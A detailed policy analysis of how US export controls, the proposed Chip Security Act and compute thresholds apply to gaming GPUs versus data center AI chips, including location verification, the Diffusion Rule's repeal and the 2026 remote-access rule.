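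Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away, because the signal had to go there and back. Slow equipment along the way makes the chip look farther away than it is, but it can look closer only if someone copies or steals its identity.

This location check works better for a data center than for a home. Home broadband often adds 10 milliseconds or more, which widens the circle by 1,000 kilometers or more. The check might still show that a card in Singapore was not in China, but it could not do so for a card in Hanoi, which is about 150 kilometers from the Chinese border.

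IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, which can already prove their identity remotely. Nvidia sells that ability as a data center feature, so GeForce cards would need a similar feature before the system could verify their location.

### The Chip Security Act

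Congress is considering a bill that would require checks of this kind on exported AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the US House of Representatives in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026.

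The measure was not yet law in December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. Both houses still had to pass the defense bill, which they have done every year for more than half a century.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must help show whether someone has illegally diverted a product, using techniques that are feasible at the time. The department could choose among several kinds, which US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists in an earlier version:

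- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certificates from an American-headquartered company that it still controls the chips
- location checks using signals to a trusted server
- other mechanisms that the department approves

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits might give smugglers time to move chips before an inspector arrives, and wants inspections at random or on very short notice. This criticism is sensible for data centers, but audits would hardly work for gaming cards, because inspectors can't visit every buyer's home and no American company controls a card after a shop has sold it. Location checks are the only listed option that could practically apply to gaming cards.

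Whether the act would apply to gaming cards depends on how the final text defines covered products. The original bill defined them by their ECCNs, including 3A090 and 4A090, so an exported RTX 5090 would need a security mechanism and an RTX 5090D would not, because only the 5090 has a TPP above 4,800. But *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a draft that explicitly excludes consumer hardware. If that exclusion survives, the Commerce Department will again have to decide which cards are consumer hardware.

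Neither definition would require a mechanism on a card that stays in the United States. Nvidia might still include one in every card, because making a single version is simpler and cards are often resold.

### Nvidia's objections and the replies

Nvidia's main public objection has been security. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned its executives over fears that the H20 contained tracking features. Nvidia responded with a statement denying that its products contained kill switches, backdoors or spyware, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The company also urged American officials to drop plans for hardware tracking or remote shutdown, which it called "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

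Nvidia's objection is much stronger against remote shutdown than against location checks. An attacker who took over a shutdown system could disable computers at hospitals and companies, whereas access to location checks would mostly reveal where chips were. The bill does not appear to require remote shutdown. CSIS says the draft would prohibit features that could disable a chip without due process, and ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version did not require companies to include either location tracking or remote shutdown.

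The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, replies that location checks would use functions already in modern data center GPUs, need only a software update, and introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. That may be true, but the new software could have flaws.

The industry has also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's own representatives told him "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

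Nvidia's later actions support Foster. Eastland reports that in December the company said it would require customers outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for American audits. This shows that such tracking is feasible in data centers, where a professional operator can install and maintain the software, but it provides little evidence about gaming cards.

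Other sponsors have defended the bill mainly by pointing to smuggling. Huizenga said some in the industry claimed not to know of any smuggling, but that the problem remained unsolved. Representative John Moolenaar cited criminal charges against three people accused of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

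### Cost, security and privacy in the home

Some of these mechanisms would add little to the price of a card, but others would add more. Aarne and Petrie discuss a separate security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and suggest that spending even 10 percent of an AI chip's cost on it might be acceptable. Ten percent of the price of a $1,999 RTX 5090 would be about $200. Manufacturers would also have to help millions of customers when licenses failed to renew, and would need to keep issuing licenses for old cards or let those cards slow down.

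A product that anyone can buy is harder to secure, because an attacker can practice on cheap cards and then use a successful method on every card of that model. Aarne and Petrie warn that chip companies often compromise on security testing in the rush to release products. They also point out that an attacker needs only a few compromised chips to fine-tune a model illegally, but a large number to train a powerful one. A limit on gaming cards is therefore more likely to work against someone using a stockpile of cards than against someone using just one. Aarne and Petrie think an international agreement could probably leave out consumer GPUs.

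A missed location check would also be weaker evidence of smuggling for a gaming GPU than for a data center chip. If a thousand chips in a registered data center stop responding to location checks, an inspector has good reason to visit. Gaming computers are off for much of the day, and their owners move house, travel, sell them and disconnect them from the internet. A regulator could require cards to check in regularly or lose performance, but that would penalize people with poor internet connections as well as smugglers.

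Players already accept some technical restrictions, and CNAS (2024) notes that iPhones and video games use similar mechanisms. But those usually protect the owner from theft or the publisher from piracy, and a buyer who dislikes them can choose another product. A license for a graphics card would link the card to a person in the manufacturer's records, and frequent renewals could reveal how much that person used it. Location checks would add the owner's internet address and roughly where they are.

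The Center for AI Safety says companies would run the checks themselves and notify the government only after confirming that someone had diverted a chip. The government would then not see most of the information, but Nvidia would still hold it, and a court or a hacker might obtain it. Sastry and colleagues think remote enforcement may be justified only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high. A fixed limit on linking cards would raise far fewer privacy concerns, because the card could enforce it without sending any information out.

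## Thresholds on the total amount of compute

A limit on the combined performance of chips used together could avoid affecting gamers without the need to define a gaming card or alter its circuits. One RTX 5090 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,704, and an enthusiast with two has about 13,400. A data center with 100,000 H100s has almost 1.6 billion. A government could set a limit almost anywhere between those figures without affecting households.

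A limit on total compute is usually set in aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of every chip in a group. The difficult part is deciding which chips to count and finding out who is using them. The United States has written two sets of export rules based on aggregate TPP and repealed the first without ever enforcing it.

### Country allocations and the yearly allowance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a license to export chips covered by ECCN 3A090.a to any country. BIS wanted to keep the largest clusters, those able to train the most advanced models, out of places from which chips or finished models might reach China.

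Companies based in 18 close allies, such as Japan and Germany, could generally have used a license exception if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. China, the rest of Country Group D:5 and Macau stayed under the existing restrictions. Buyers everywhere else faced limits on aggregate TPP:

| Limit | Aggregate TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's yearly allowance, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
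| One country's total under ordinary licenses, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the limits for approved companies so that their clusters would be about a year behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. These companies' chips did not count against their host country's allocation. BIS gave the example of a company whose licensed chips counted against the country's total until the company was approved and had its own allocation. A country could get up to twice the standard amount if its government gave the United States security assurances.

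Like any limit per buyer, the yearly allowance was weak because it applied separately to each company that owned chips. BIS also planned to count only licensed chips against a country's total. Thirty companies using the full allowance could therefore have received 807 million TPP in one year, more than their country's allocation for three years.

As a precaution, BIS required each buyer to certify how much it had received from all sellers that year. Exporters had to send BIS these certificates and report any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. An official might have noticed 30 new companies at one address, but probably not 30 companies with different addresses and directors.

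### Gaming cards under the Diffusion Rule

One RTX 5090 would have used 0.02 percent of a buyer's yearly allowance, but shops could not have relied on the allowance to sell it, because exporters had to obtain a certificate and then ship directly to the final owner. These requirements are practical for a cloud company ordering servers, but not for a customer buying a graphics card.

BIS instead exempted gaming cards based on their purpose. A license exception called Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) already covered fast gaming cards in some countries, and BIS extended it to everywhere except Macau and D:5 countries. Companies based in any of those places were also excluded. ACA had no quantity limit, and shipments under it would not have counted toward a country's allocation because they were not licensed.

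A company in Malaysia could therefore have bought 100,000 RTX 5090s, with as much TPP as 42,000 H100s, without using any of its allowance or its country's allocation. The Diffusion Rule counted chips in groups but, like earlier rules, still depended on how a gaming card was defined.

For gaming cards bound for China, the rule did take quantity into account. An exporter using the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) exception had to tell BIS whether the buyer would put the cards in a cluster and, if so, the finished cluster's aggregate TPP. Officials could therefore have treated an order for office workstations differently from an order for the same cards in a data center, although the exporter would usually have had to take the buyer's word for how the cards would be used. Officials would also consider whether a card exceeded a TPP of 2,800 or a memory bandwidth of 1,000 gigabytes per second,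 as both the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090 do.

### Non-enforcement and repeal

Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 12, after complaints from allied governments and AI companies, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* adds that the head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The older controls on chips for China remained.

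The repeal took another 18 months, during which the published regulations were misleading. A copy on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in August 2026, still included instructions for calculating TPP for countries with an allocation. The Diffusion Rule had also moved an older license requirement, for Chinese-owned companies outside China, into the same section as the new worldwide requirement. Exporters asked whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had stopped enforcing both, and BIS explained in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had not.

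According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the November 2026 rule removed the allocations and the yearly allowance, and BIS noted in it that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". There is therefore no record of whether country allocations would have limited large clusters or whether shell companies would have made them ineffective.

The repeal also matters for gaming cards, because a supplier cannot use License Exception ACA to send RTX 5090s to shops in Singapore or the other four countries that the November rule added unless BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's wider version of the exception.

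### The 12 million TPP limit

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent time on them in other countries. BIS had once advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this service mainly by controlling the chips a data center needs to provide it.

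An exporter needs a license to send covered chips to a foreign data center if it knows the data center gives, or will give, companies based in Macau or D:5 countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. "Knows" includes being aware of a high probability that this is or will be the case. BIS decides applications case by case. The rule doesn't apply to data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported.

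The 12 million limit applies to the compute these companies can access, regardless of the size of the data center or the shipment. An operator with 100,000 H100s is below the limit if it rents 700 of them to Chinese companies. If an operator has only 800 H100s but rents them all to Chinese companies, it is above the limit, and an exporter would need a license to send it even one more.

The National Law Review (2026) converted the limit into numbers of data center chips, including the B300 and H100 figures below. The other rows use the same method.

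| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | about 54,000 | 223 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | about 8,000 | about 1,500 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,790 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 2,271 |
| L4 | about 1,940 | about 6,200 |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | Not counted |
| H20 | 2,368 | Not counted |

WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, since the Diffusion Rule allowed one buyer more than twice as much computing power a year without a license. In May 2025, BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. The 758 H100s would draw only about half a megawatt, and the 1,790 RTX 5090s about one. Either set of chips would need nearly three years to train GPT-4, even if the RTX 5090s ran as close to their peak speed as the H100s. The limit therefore affects many data centers that could not train a frontier model but could fine-tune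 smaller models or run finished ones for many users.

### Which gaming cards count

The rule covers everything in ECCN 3A090 except the high-bandwidth memory in paragraph c. It also covers computers that contain the covered chips. None of the law firms' summaries describes an exemption for consumer products, so RTX 5090s and RTX 4090s should count toward the 12 million.

Cards that the entry excludes as gaming products do not count toward the total, however many an operator has. An operator outside China could give Chinese companies access to 10,000 RTX 5090Ds, with a combined TPP of 47.5 million, and its official total would be zero. The operator would have to get the cards from China or persuade a supplier to ship them elsewhere, but neither seems very difficult.

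BIS could close this gap by counting every GPU in the data center, regardless of its classification. Someone who installs 2,000 cards in server racks is not using them for gaming, even if they are sold as gaming cards. The government would then no longer need to define a gaming product, which is the main advantage of a group threshold.

BIS already applies a similar threshold to supercomputers. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license for many ordinary chips if they know the chips will go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200,000 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, or half that on 64-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, which is enough space for about 400 server racks. Nvidia did not slow the RTX 5090D's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which runs at about 105 trillion operations per second. About 1,900 of these cards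 in that space would therefore qualify as a supercomputer. An owner could avoid meeting the definition by spreading the racks over a larger building.

### Linked data centers and split orders

The 12 million limit applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight describes as separate sites connected, physically or digitally, so that they work as a single pool. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by putting 600 H100s in each of two buildings and renting them out together.

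A Chinese company could still rent 600 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, giving it nearly eight times the limit while each operator stayed below it. If the company ran a finished model at all ten sites, splitting the work would waste almost no computing power. Training one model across them would waste some, and might turn the sites into linked data centers, but the operators might not know what the others were doing.

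A limit on total compute is harder to apply to online marketplaces for gaming cards. Suppose a website rents out 5,000 RTX 5090s that belong to people in many countries, and Chinese companies use 2,000 of them. Those 2,000 cards exceed the limit if the rule treats cards rented through one website as a single pool, but no home comes close if the rule treats each one as a separate site. The website has the customer records but may own no hardware, and the people who own the hardware may not know who is renting it.

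### Knowing the customer's customers

A supplier that sells chips to a foreign data center must be ready to show BIS how the data center checks its customers. The checks must cover whether people or companies in Macau or D:5 countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

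Holland & Knight explains that the control can also apply when a data center's customer is based outside China but is training models for a Chinese company. A supplier selling to a data center in Thailand might therefore have to ask about a Singaporean customer's clients.

A threshold on total compute distinguishes a cloud company from a distributor better than any performance figure for a single card. An order for 2,000 RTX 5090s from a cloud company would require the full set of checks, while a distributor sending 200 to computer shops has no data center to ask about. The threshold works less well if the cloud company buys its cards in 90 orders of about 20 from different shops, because no single order would give a seller reason to ask questions.

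Buying in small lots would not make the data center's service legal. The rule also applies to operators that had no part in importing the chips, because BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a new transfer that needs its approval. Operators that were already providing this much access have 90 days from the rule's effective date, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS can threaten to cut off future American supplies. That threat would worry a cloud company that orders from Nvidia more than it would worry a company that buys cards from shops.

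BIS has also claimed that an older control applies to some data centers below 12 million TPP. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips "for an entity" based in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS now says this requirement has always covered chips in a data center where such an entity remotely uses more than half of the total computing power. On that reading, even a rental business with 20 RTX 5090s could be covered if a Chinese company used 11 of them. The older control allows some license exceptions, possibly including NAC for gaming cards.

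WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of the rule. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. BIS's power to license chip shipments is well established, so the rule is more open to legal challenge where it applies to operators whose chips are already installed.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

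A data center does not need to count computing power that it provides only for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. The systems must not generate new content, and BIS must receive a report on the arrangement. Legal 500 expects the exclusion to help some social media and e-commerce companies.

The exclusion depends on how someone uses the chips, which is easier to change than how a company designs or advertises them. The same servers could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. The training would end the exclusion, but BIS would have to find out about it from the operator's records or an informant. Legal 500 lists the details of the exclusion among the questions BIS has left open.

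### The cluster threshold of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required owners of computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power, regardless of who used it. The requirement applied to clusters whose machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

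The order didn't specify the bit length of the numbers, which made the threshold ambiguous. Reaching it would take about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, but half as many at 8 bits. It would take about 239,000 RTX 5090s at 16 bits, but 60,000 at 4 bits. TPP avoids this problem because it accounts for bit length. At 16 bits, the order's threshold was about 130 times the November 2026 limit.

An owner could have avoided reporting by dividing a cluster between two sites or using slower links. Gaming cards connected by 10-gigabit Ethernet would not have counted, however many there were. That omission was reasonable in 2023, when large training runs needed fast links, but training methods that send less data have since made it harder to defend. In September 2024, BIS proposed detailed reporting rules that would have raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, exempting more clusters.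 BIS had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Thresholds on training compute

Thresholds on training compute apply regardless of the hardware used. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models above 10²⁶. A gamer with one RTX 5090 running at 30 percent of its 16-bit speed would need about 2,500 years to reach even the European threshold.

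A developer that splits training across 50 sites is legally required to count the operations from all of them towards these thresholds. The total is much harder for anyone else to check, however, because there is no large building or power supply to notice, and in a volunteer network it may be unclear who the developer is. Covenant-72B, one of the largest models trained over the internet, used about a twentieth of the European threshold. If such runs keep growing 20-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured, one could reach that threshold a year after Covenant-72B.

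Developers can also stay below a training threshold by starting with someone else's model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the parameters of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Published models would have stayed exempt even after further training, as long as that training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the original total, whichever was higher. A company could therefore have trained a published model further, using as much compute as GPT-4 needed, and exported the result freely.

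Fine-tuning on a gaming card takes far less compute than any of these thresholds. Adapting a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one five-millionth of the European threshold. Running a finished model does not count toward the thresholds. Regulators can use training thresholds to identify the companies that build the largest models, but not to control someone who downloads an open-weight model and misuses it.

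### A treaty limit of 16 H100s

People who want an international treaty to prevent dangerous AI from being built anywhere propose much lower limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require governments to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 253,000, roughly a fiftieth of the November 2026 limit.

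The draft's two limits support each other. Sixteen H100s running at 30 percent of their peak speed would take more than six years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so someone with a cluster too small to monitor could not easily carry out a banned training run.

A cluster of only 38 RTX 5090s, costing about $76,000 at the launch price, would exceed the limit. No household is likely to have that many, but an esports arena could easily have them in one room on one network. An internet café with cheaper cards, such as the RTX 5060, would need about 200 to exceed the limit. Governments would have to inspect some of these places or exempt them, and an exemption would require a definition of gaming.

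Scattering GPUs across many small groups is also a serious problem at this scale. A hundred groups with 37 RTX 5090s each would all be below the limit, and together they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 25 days. Even if slow connections wasted three-quarters of their computing power, they would finish in a little over three months. Under the draft, they could count as one cluster because they were connected, but inspectors would have to find them first. The draft would also have governments monitor chip production, which is practical for data center chips. To find a hundred groups of gaming cards, governments would probably also have to trace the cards through shops and resale sites, which would affect the ordinary buyers whom a limit on clusters is meant to spare.

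## Narrow and broad rules compared

Since a limit on clusters spares gamers only if it is high, a government still has to decide how much of the consumer market its rules should cover. It has four main options:

- exempt consumer GPUs entirely, however fast they are
- exempt them if exporters give notice of each sale and the government can refuse it
- apply one technical threshold to every chip, whatever its purpose
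- regulate all capable hardware, including sales at home

American export law currently mixes the first two, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 as the dividing line.

| | Full exemption | Notice and refusal | One threshold for every chip | All capable hardware, including home sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful use it could stop | Large projects that need data center GPUs | Large projects that order fast gaming cards openly | Large projects that use any chip above the threshold | Large projects and, in principle, misuse by one person with one card |
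| Harmless use it burdens | Almost none | Sales of the fastest gaming cards to restricted countries | Sales of many ordinary cards to restricted countries | Every purchase of a capable graphics card |
| Easiest way around it | Buying gaming cards in bulk | Splitting orders among companies with no visible link | Buying chips that score just below the threshold | Buying used cards privately |
| Work for officials | Deciding which products are for consumers | Reviewing notices before a deadline | Licensing retail products | Recording millions of sales and resales |
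| Effect of time | The exempt cards become more capable | More cards reach the notice level | Cheaper cards reach the threshold unless officials raise it | Slower hardware becomes worth regulating as software improves |

### Sales of gaming and data center GPUs

Nvidia took in $11.4 billion from gaming and $115.2 billion from data centers in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The following year, it took in about $16 billion from gaming and $194 billion from data centers. Losing a given share of its gaming exports would therefore cost Nvidia much less than losing the same share of its data center exports.

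More gaming GPUs are sold than data center GPUs. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped by all makers in 2024. Revenue gives a rough estimate of data center unit sales. Nvidia's data center revenue in fiscal 2025 included about $102 billion from computing hardware, excluding networking, which would pay for 3.4 million H100s at $30,000 each.

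The two markets were closer in computing power. If the average gaming card had a TPP of 1,200, about that of an RTX 5060, the cards shipped in 2024 totaled 42 billion TPP. The 3.4 million H100s would total 54 billion. Both figures are rough, since Nvidia also sold other data center chips and large customers probably paid less than $30,000 per H100. The gap has probably widened since 2024, because data center revenue has grown faster and newer data center chips provide more TPP per dollar.

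Very few gamers own a card fast enough to require notice. In Valve's surveys of users of its Steam game store, the RTX 4090 has usually been in about 1 percent of computers. The RTX 5080, the second-fastest card in Nvidia's current range, has a TPP of about 3,600. If all the thresholds in ECCN 3A090 applied to gaming cards, they would cover Nvidia's current range down to the RTX 5070, but not the RTX 5060 Ti, which has a TPP of about 1,520.

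BIS could exempt gaming GPUs by raising a single threshold to a TPP of 7,000, just above the RTX 5090, but this would also exempt the A100, which has a TPP of 4,992. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. No single TPP figure covers the A100 and leaves out the RTX 5090, so a government that wants both results needs another specification or a test of purpose.

### How much work each design would create

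IAPS reports that BIS had a budget of $191 million and requested $223 million for fiscal year 2025. Congress kept the budget at $191 million that year and raised it to about $235 million for 2026. BIS's roughly 600 employees write the rules, investigate violations and decide about 40,000 license applications a year for every kind of product on the control list. IAPS describes the agency as understaffed and reliant on outdated tools.

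Controls on data center chips have added few license applications. BIS expected 375 more a year from its January 2025 foundry rule, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, and about 100 from its January 2026 rule. The numbers are small because companies buy these chips in large orders. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that BIS approved 879,868 chips for China across 21 applications, based on license records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. That is an average of nearly 42,000 chips per application.

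A notice system for gaming cards would also be manageable if distributors placed most of the orders. A million cards a year, shipped in lots of 1,000, would produce 1,000 notices. A single threshold that covered mid-range cards would create more work. If exporters sent five million of them to restricted countries in lots of 500, BIS would receive 10,000 more applications, a quarter of its present load.

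BIS controls exports, so regulating domestic sales would require Congress to pass a new law and probably pay for a new agency. If just 1 percent of the 35 million cards shipped in 2024 had required individual approval, there would have been 350,000 applications, nearly nine times as many as BIS handles now.

A quick background check on the buyer at the shop would cost less than a license application. The FBI's background check system for gun sales processes more than 25 million checks a year, so a government could check every buyer of a graphics card. But gun checks look for criminal convictions and other disqualifying records, and no such record identifies a person who plans to misuse an AI model. Officials could instead look for people who accumulate hundreds of cards, but they would also have to record resales. Federal gun law doesn't require checks for most private sales, and a similar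 gap would be serious for graphics cards because gamers often sell their old ones.

### What careful review missed

Reviewing few applications does not guarantee good decisions. Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that committee chairman Brian Mast calls fronts for smuggling. Freedom Bunker adds that New York Times reporters found empty offices at both companies' addresses. It isn't clear whether BIS approved sales through them. But if such companies can appear in applications for tens of thousands of data center chips, they could easily appear in notices for a few hundred gaming cards.

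The review also took more than half a year, according to an Nvidia spokesperson, whereas exporters of fast gaming cards need to give only 25 days' notice. In that time, BIS can identify an order that needs a closer look, but it has little time to investigate who owns the buyer.

Officials also disagree about which buyers to refuse. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, yet they received approval for 272,000 of the chips, nearly a third of the total. Chris McGuire, a former American official, calls that share "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* and questions whether the Commerce Department conducted a serious security review. The department replied that its January 2026 rule adds significant national security requirements.

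Approvals are also a poor measure of deliveries. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that companies had sought permission for 3.4 million chips, and that Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. A Commerce official told the committee in July that very few had shipped. The approvals are therefore better evidence of how BIS makes decisions than of how much computing power China gained.

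### Why people want to move thresholds in opposite directions

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) criticized the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP per buyer as already outdated, saying that some members' products had nearly quadrupled in TPP over two years. On this view, a fixed limit gradually comes to cover ordinary business, so it has to rise as chips improve.

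In a March 2023 essay in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system. He proposed that governments lower it as training methods became more efficient.

The disagreement is about the purpose of a limit. A government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals can raise the limit as the best chips improve, but one that wants to keep a dangerous capability out of reach has to lower it as algorithms improve. If the 26.9 million TPP allowance rose at the rate the Semiconductor Industry Association described, it would reach about 108 million in two years. If it instead fell to offset the sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Epoch AI estimates, it would drop to about 750,000 in the same period, equivalent to 112 RTX 5090s and 144 times lower than the other limit.

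Nvidia's designs will determine how quickly the 4,800 limit covers more gaming cards. The RTX 4090 had about 2.3 times the TPP of the RTX 3090, but the RTX 5090 has only 27 percent more than the RTX 4090. If the RTX 5080's successor gains 27 percent, its TPP will be about 4,600 and exporters can still send it to China without notice. A gain as large as the RTX 4090's would take it past 8,000.

### Whether the Diffusion Rule reached gamers

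The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS in April 2025 that the Diffusion Rule applied to "both data center and consumer products". It said the rule would burden gaming, education and agriculture, which it considered unrelated to national security. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, had made a similar objection in January, writing that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware".

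These statements describe the rule's classifications correctly but exaggerate its effect on gamers, because License Exception ACA would have covered the fastest gaming cards in most countries. The association mentioned that exception only in a list of provisions to simplify, and did not say that it covered gaming cards.

Nvidia's report to investors also described a narrower rule than its public statement did. Tom's Hardware's *US AI Diffusion Policy may harm Nvidia's sales* lists the products the filing names as affected, from the A100 to the RTX 6000 Ada workstation card, and none is a GeForce card. The article raises the possibility that retailers might exceed the yearly allowance because they buy thousands of fast cards, although no individual gamer would exceed it. The exception for gaming cards would have removed that problem.

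To use the exception, a distributor would still have had to know that its buyer was not based in China or owned by a company there. That is easy to establish when the buyer is a national chain of computer shops but harder when it is a small online seller.

The association had a stronger complaint about unfinished chips that fall under the foundry rule's presumption. In its example, the government counted the same dies toward several countries' limits as they moved between factories, so dies with a real capacity of 900,000 TPP used up 2.7 million TPP of the allocations. Counting dies this way could have affected gaming chips from a small company that BIS had not approved.

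### Focused controls or simple ones

One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that simpler controls would be more effective because exporters would make fewer mistakes. The agency conceded in its October 2023 rule that broad controls, such as a ban on exports to a whole country, can be less complex than focused ones, but said focused controls do less harm to civilian trade.

The agency has the better argument on gaming cards. A complicated rule means some extra work and legal fees for perhaps thousands of exporters, while a simple rule without a consumer exemption could affect millions of buyers. The Semiconductor Industry Association also wants simple rules, but the simplest test would subject more of its members' products to export controls.

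The agency rejected one simple way to exempt gaming computers. A commenter asked it to exempt civilian products that contained only one controlled chip, unless someone was using the product to evade a license requirement. That would have exempted a gaming computer with one RTX 4090. The agency refused because companies could have put controlled chips into larger products to avoid the rules.

IAPS also supports focused controls, but not permanently. It advises BIS to keep the distinction between consumer and data center chips for now, because nobody has proposed a technical definition precise enough to resist manipulation by chip designers. In the meantime, it wants BIS to:

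- monitor how many consumer GPUs reach countries of concern and whether buyers use them for large AI projects
- refuse license exceptions to blacklisted companies and others with close ties to them
- refuse exceptions for future gaming cards that are highly suitable for large AI projects
- make chip companies investigate their customers as a condition of using the exceptions

These are sensible improvements to a notice system, but BIS can refuse a license exception only for a card that needs one, and the RTX 5090D does not, however well it suits AI. To restrict it, BIS would have to rewrite the exclusion or use another control, such as a letter to Nvidia.

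IAPS also asks chip makers to void the warranty on cards they suspect buyers are using in data centers, and to deny those buyers support. That might discourage a company that expects Nvidia to replace faulty cards, but it would matter little to one that already buys from workshops that replace the cards' memory.

### The costs of acting early and acting late

A narrow rule can leave a gap, as it did in the Southeast Asian data center market. Companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips without a license for more than two years. After the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, data centers there expanded and Chinese companies could rent computing power from them, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters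 report that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure overseas capacity before the new rule arrived.

BIS disrupted lawful trade when it closed the gap in November 2026. A week after the rule took effect, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had stopped shipping AI GPUs to the region. Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had reportedly been told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. Data centers with no Chinese customers would have lost deliveries too.

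Giving retailers more notice before extending controls to consumer GPUs would reduce that disruption, but it would also give the buyers targeted by the controls time to stockpile. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2023 that a six-month delay to its first chip rule would have let Chinese companies buy key manufacturing equipment and parts for supercomputers. Gaming cards are even easier to stockpile because shops already hold large numbers of them.

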